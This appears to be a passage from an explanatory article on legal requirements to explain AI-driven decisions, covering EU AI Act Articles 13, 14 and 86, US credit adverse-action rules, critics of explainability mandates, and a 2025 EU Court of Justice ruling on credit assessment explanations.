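| Article | Duty | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The supplier must make the system transparent enough for its output to be interpreted, and provide instructions covering its accuracy, limitations and known risks | The organisation that uses the system |
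| 14 | The supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it | The people assigned to oversee it |
| 86 | The organisation that uses the system must explain, on request, the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision | A person whom the decision significantly and adversely affects |

All three articles were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act but depends on the same classification of high-risk systems, so it's unclear how far it applies before those dates.

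Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of people's possible tendency to trust a machine too much. Explanations can worsen this tendency if they raise people's confidence more than their accuracy, as in Hong and Roth's experiment.

The United States has required explanations for credit decisions for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that rejects an application must give the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The official commentary on the rule requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which means they must be faithful in the sense used for explanation methods. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence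 was too short.

The commentary also allows more than one way of choosing the principal reasons. A lender that adds up points for each factor may pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just qualified, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Here is a hypothetical case in which an applicant needs 60 points.

| | Points for income | Points for debts | Total |
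|---|---|---|---|
| The rejected applicant | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Average for people who only just qualified | 22 | 40 | 62 |
| Average for all applicants | 35 | 38 | 73 |

Compared with people who only just qualified, the applicant loses two points on income and ten on debts, so debts are the main reason. Compared with all applicants, the applicant loses 15 points on income and eight on debts, so income is the main reason. Both answers describe the scoring system accurately, and the lender can choose between them. If the system uses a dozen factors and the notice lists about four, the two methods could produce different lists. An outsider who sees only the notice can't tell which method the lender used.

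### Critics of the duties

Chung and colleagues argued in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that laws of this kind promise more than the technology can deliver. "Explainability" has several meanings, no explanation method is clearly the best, and each can produce wrong, misleading or incomplete explanations. If a law requires an explanation without setting a scientific standard, companies can treat the requirement as a formality. The public may then wrongly believe that somebody has checked the system.

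Two of the instruments they criticised have since been withdrawn. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025, and the European Commission abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive later that year. The AI Act and the EU's data protection law remain, so the core of the criticism still applies. The weaknesses of SHAP and language models' self-explanations also support the criticism.

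Fresz and colleagues (2024) found a similar view when they interviewed 15 experts on AI, explanation methods and certification for *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*. The experts thought explanations could help developers find biases and faults in their models, but expected them to contribute much less to certification, which relies on complete and correct information about a system. A misleading explanation may lead a certifier to approve an unsafe product, while a developer who follows one up only loses some time. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common these views are, and they took place before natural language autoencoders and similar tools appeared. But those tools also produce false statements, so the experts' reason for caution still holds.

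### Explanations as a basis for appeal

One reply to the critics is that they judge these duties by the wrong purpose. Under the AI Act's recitals, an explanation of an individual decision should give people a basis for exercising their rights. Wachter and colleagues similarly hoped counterfactual explanations would help people understand a decision, contest it or change their circumstances. An applicant who learns that a bank counted two missed payments can check her credit file, show that one belongs to somebody else and ask for a new decision without knowing how the model treats other people.

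The AI Act relies on different provisions for verification. Under Article 74, authorities supervising high-risk systems can obtain documentation and training data from the supplier. They can also demand source code if they need it to assess compliance and other testing or auditing methods have proved insufficient. The legislators therefore did not expect officials to check a system by reading the explanations it gives applicants.

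This reply answers only part of the criticism, because an appeal also depends on a true explanation. If the bank's model rejected the applicant because of her postcode, correcting the missed payments will not help her, and she may never discover the real reason. An appeal can succeed with an incomplete explanation, but the factors the explanation names must have affected the decision.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on the case of a woman whom a mobile phone operator had refused a contract after an automated credit assessment. The court held that data protection law entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to assess her, and that giving her a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company could explain how far a change in her data would have altered the result, which resembles a counterfactual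 explanation. If the company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see. Someone who doubts an explanation can therefore get an official to obtain evidence that she could not obtain herself.
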